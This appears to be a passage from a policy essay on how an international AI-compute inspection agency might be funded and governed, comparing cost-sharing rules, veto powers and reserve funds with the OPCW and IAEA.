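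At the OPCW, members that paid little often opposed extra inspections, but the leading objectors also hosted many of the plants that would be inspected. Under an AI agreement, most governments could vote on inspections with no prospect of being inspected themselves, so the OPCW's experience is weaker evidence of how they would vote. Its experience with challenge inspections is more reassuring about overuse, since no member had requested one by the end of 2024 even though requests were free.

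States with no compute may also have good reasons to want many inspections. Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligent AI built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right, inspecting American and Chinese data centres is close to a pure public good, and a small country that votes for inspections has a real interest in them. A government that worries mainly about job losses or the balance of power between the United States and China will value the inspections less.

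Making the agency pay for stoppages would barely change how small members vote, because a state with a 0.1 per cent share would still pay only about $2,200 per inspection, up from $50. If the agency's budget were fixed, though, each stoppage would use up the money for about 40 other visits, and members would have to choose between them. Technical standards for when inspectors may stop chips, like those that determine where the IAEA sends its inspectors, would probably limit overinspection more reliably than charging the agency.

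MIRI's draft has the opposite weakness. Both the United States and China would have to approve every challenge inspection, so each could block inspections on its own territory. The limit of 20 such inspections a year in any one country would then rarely matter. Other members would pay nothing and could request inspections but would have no vote.

### When two governments pay most of the budget

Late payments by the United States and China caused a cash crisis at the IAEA in 2026, although the two countries owe less than half of its budget. Every plausible rule for dividing the cost of AI inspections, except the UN scale, would make an inspectorate depend on them more than the IAEA does. The table shows how long the inspectorate's money would last if both countries paid late and everyone else paid on 1 January, assuming steady spending and no reserve.

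| Funding rule | Share owed by the United States and China | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| UN scale | 42% | End of July |
| Half UN scale, half compute | 62% | Mid-May |
| Hosted compute | 82% | Early March |
| MIRI's draft | 100% | At once |

The two governments would also be the most closely inspected. Under MIRI's draft, either could cut off funding, veto the technical staff's decisions and refuse to approve a budget. If a country were accused of hiding a data centre, the members of the inspection team would also need its approval. Gujarat's auditors became far more accurate under a system in which factories could no longer choose them, so this last power may be the most likely to produce lenient inspections. A treaty could remove it without changing who pays.

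The United States and China would each have some protection if the other refused to pay. The draft has both run their own verification programmes, presumably at their own expense, and gives them everything the shared inspectorate learns. Both would probably pay for inspections because they wanted the information, as NATO members did when they inspected Russia and its former allies under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Other countries would suffer more if the shared inspectorate ran out of money, since few could afford to replace it and few would get access to American and Chinese data centres.

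An AI inspectorate could penalize late payment more effectively than the IAEA can. Under MIRI's draft treaty, members need the inspectorate's approval to move or sell AI chips, so it could refuse approval to a member in arrears. A government whose companies were waiting for new chips would have good reason to pay quickly. But the United States and China could each veto the refusal, so unless the treaty made the penalty automatic, it would work only against other members.

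A large reserve would be easier to agree on and is cheap by the industry's standards. A reserve covering one year's budget would take a single payment of $300 million. An endowment of $7.5 billion, about 0.75 per cent of one year's spending on AI infrastructure, would pay for inspections indefinitely if it earned 4 per cent, though the budget would not grow with inflation. Members could fund the endowment with a temporary chip levy of $125 per H100-equivalent over five years, if sales stayed at 12 million a year. The two governments could then no longer obstruct inspections by paying late, though they could still obstruct them in other ways.
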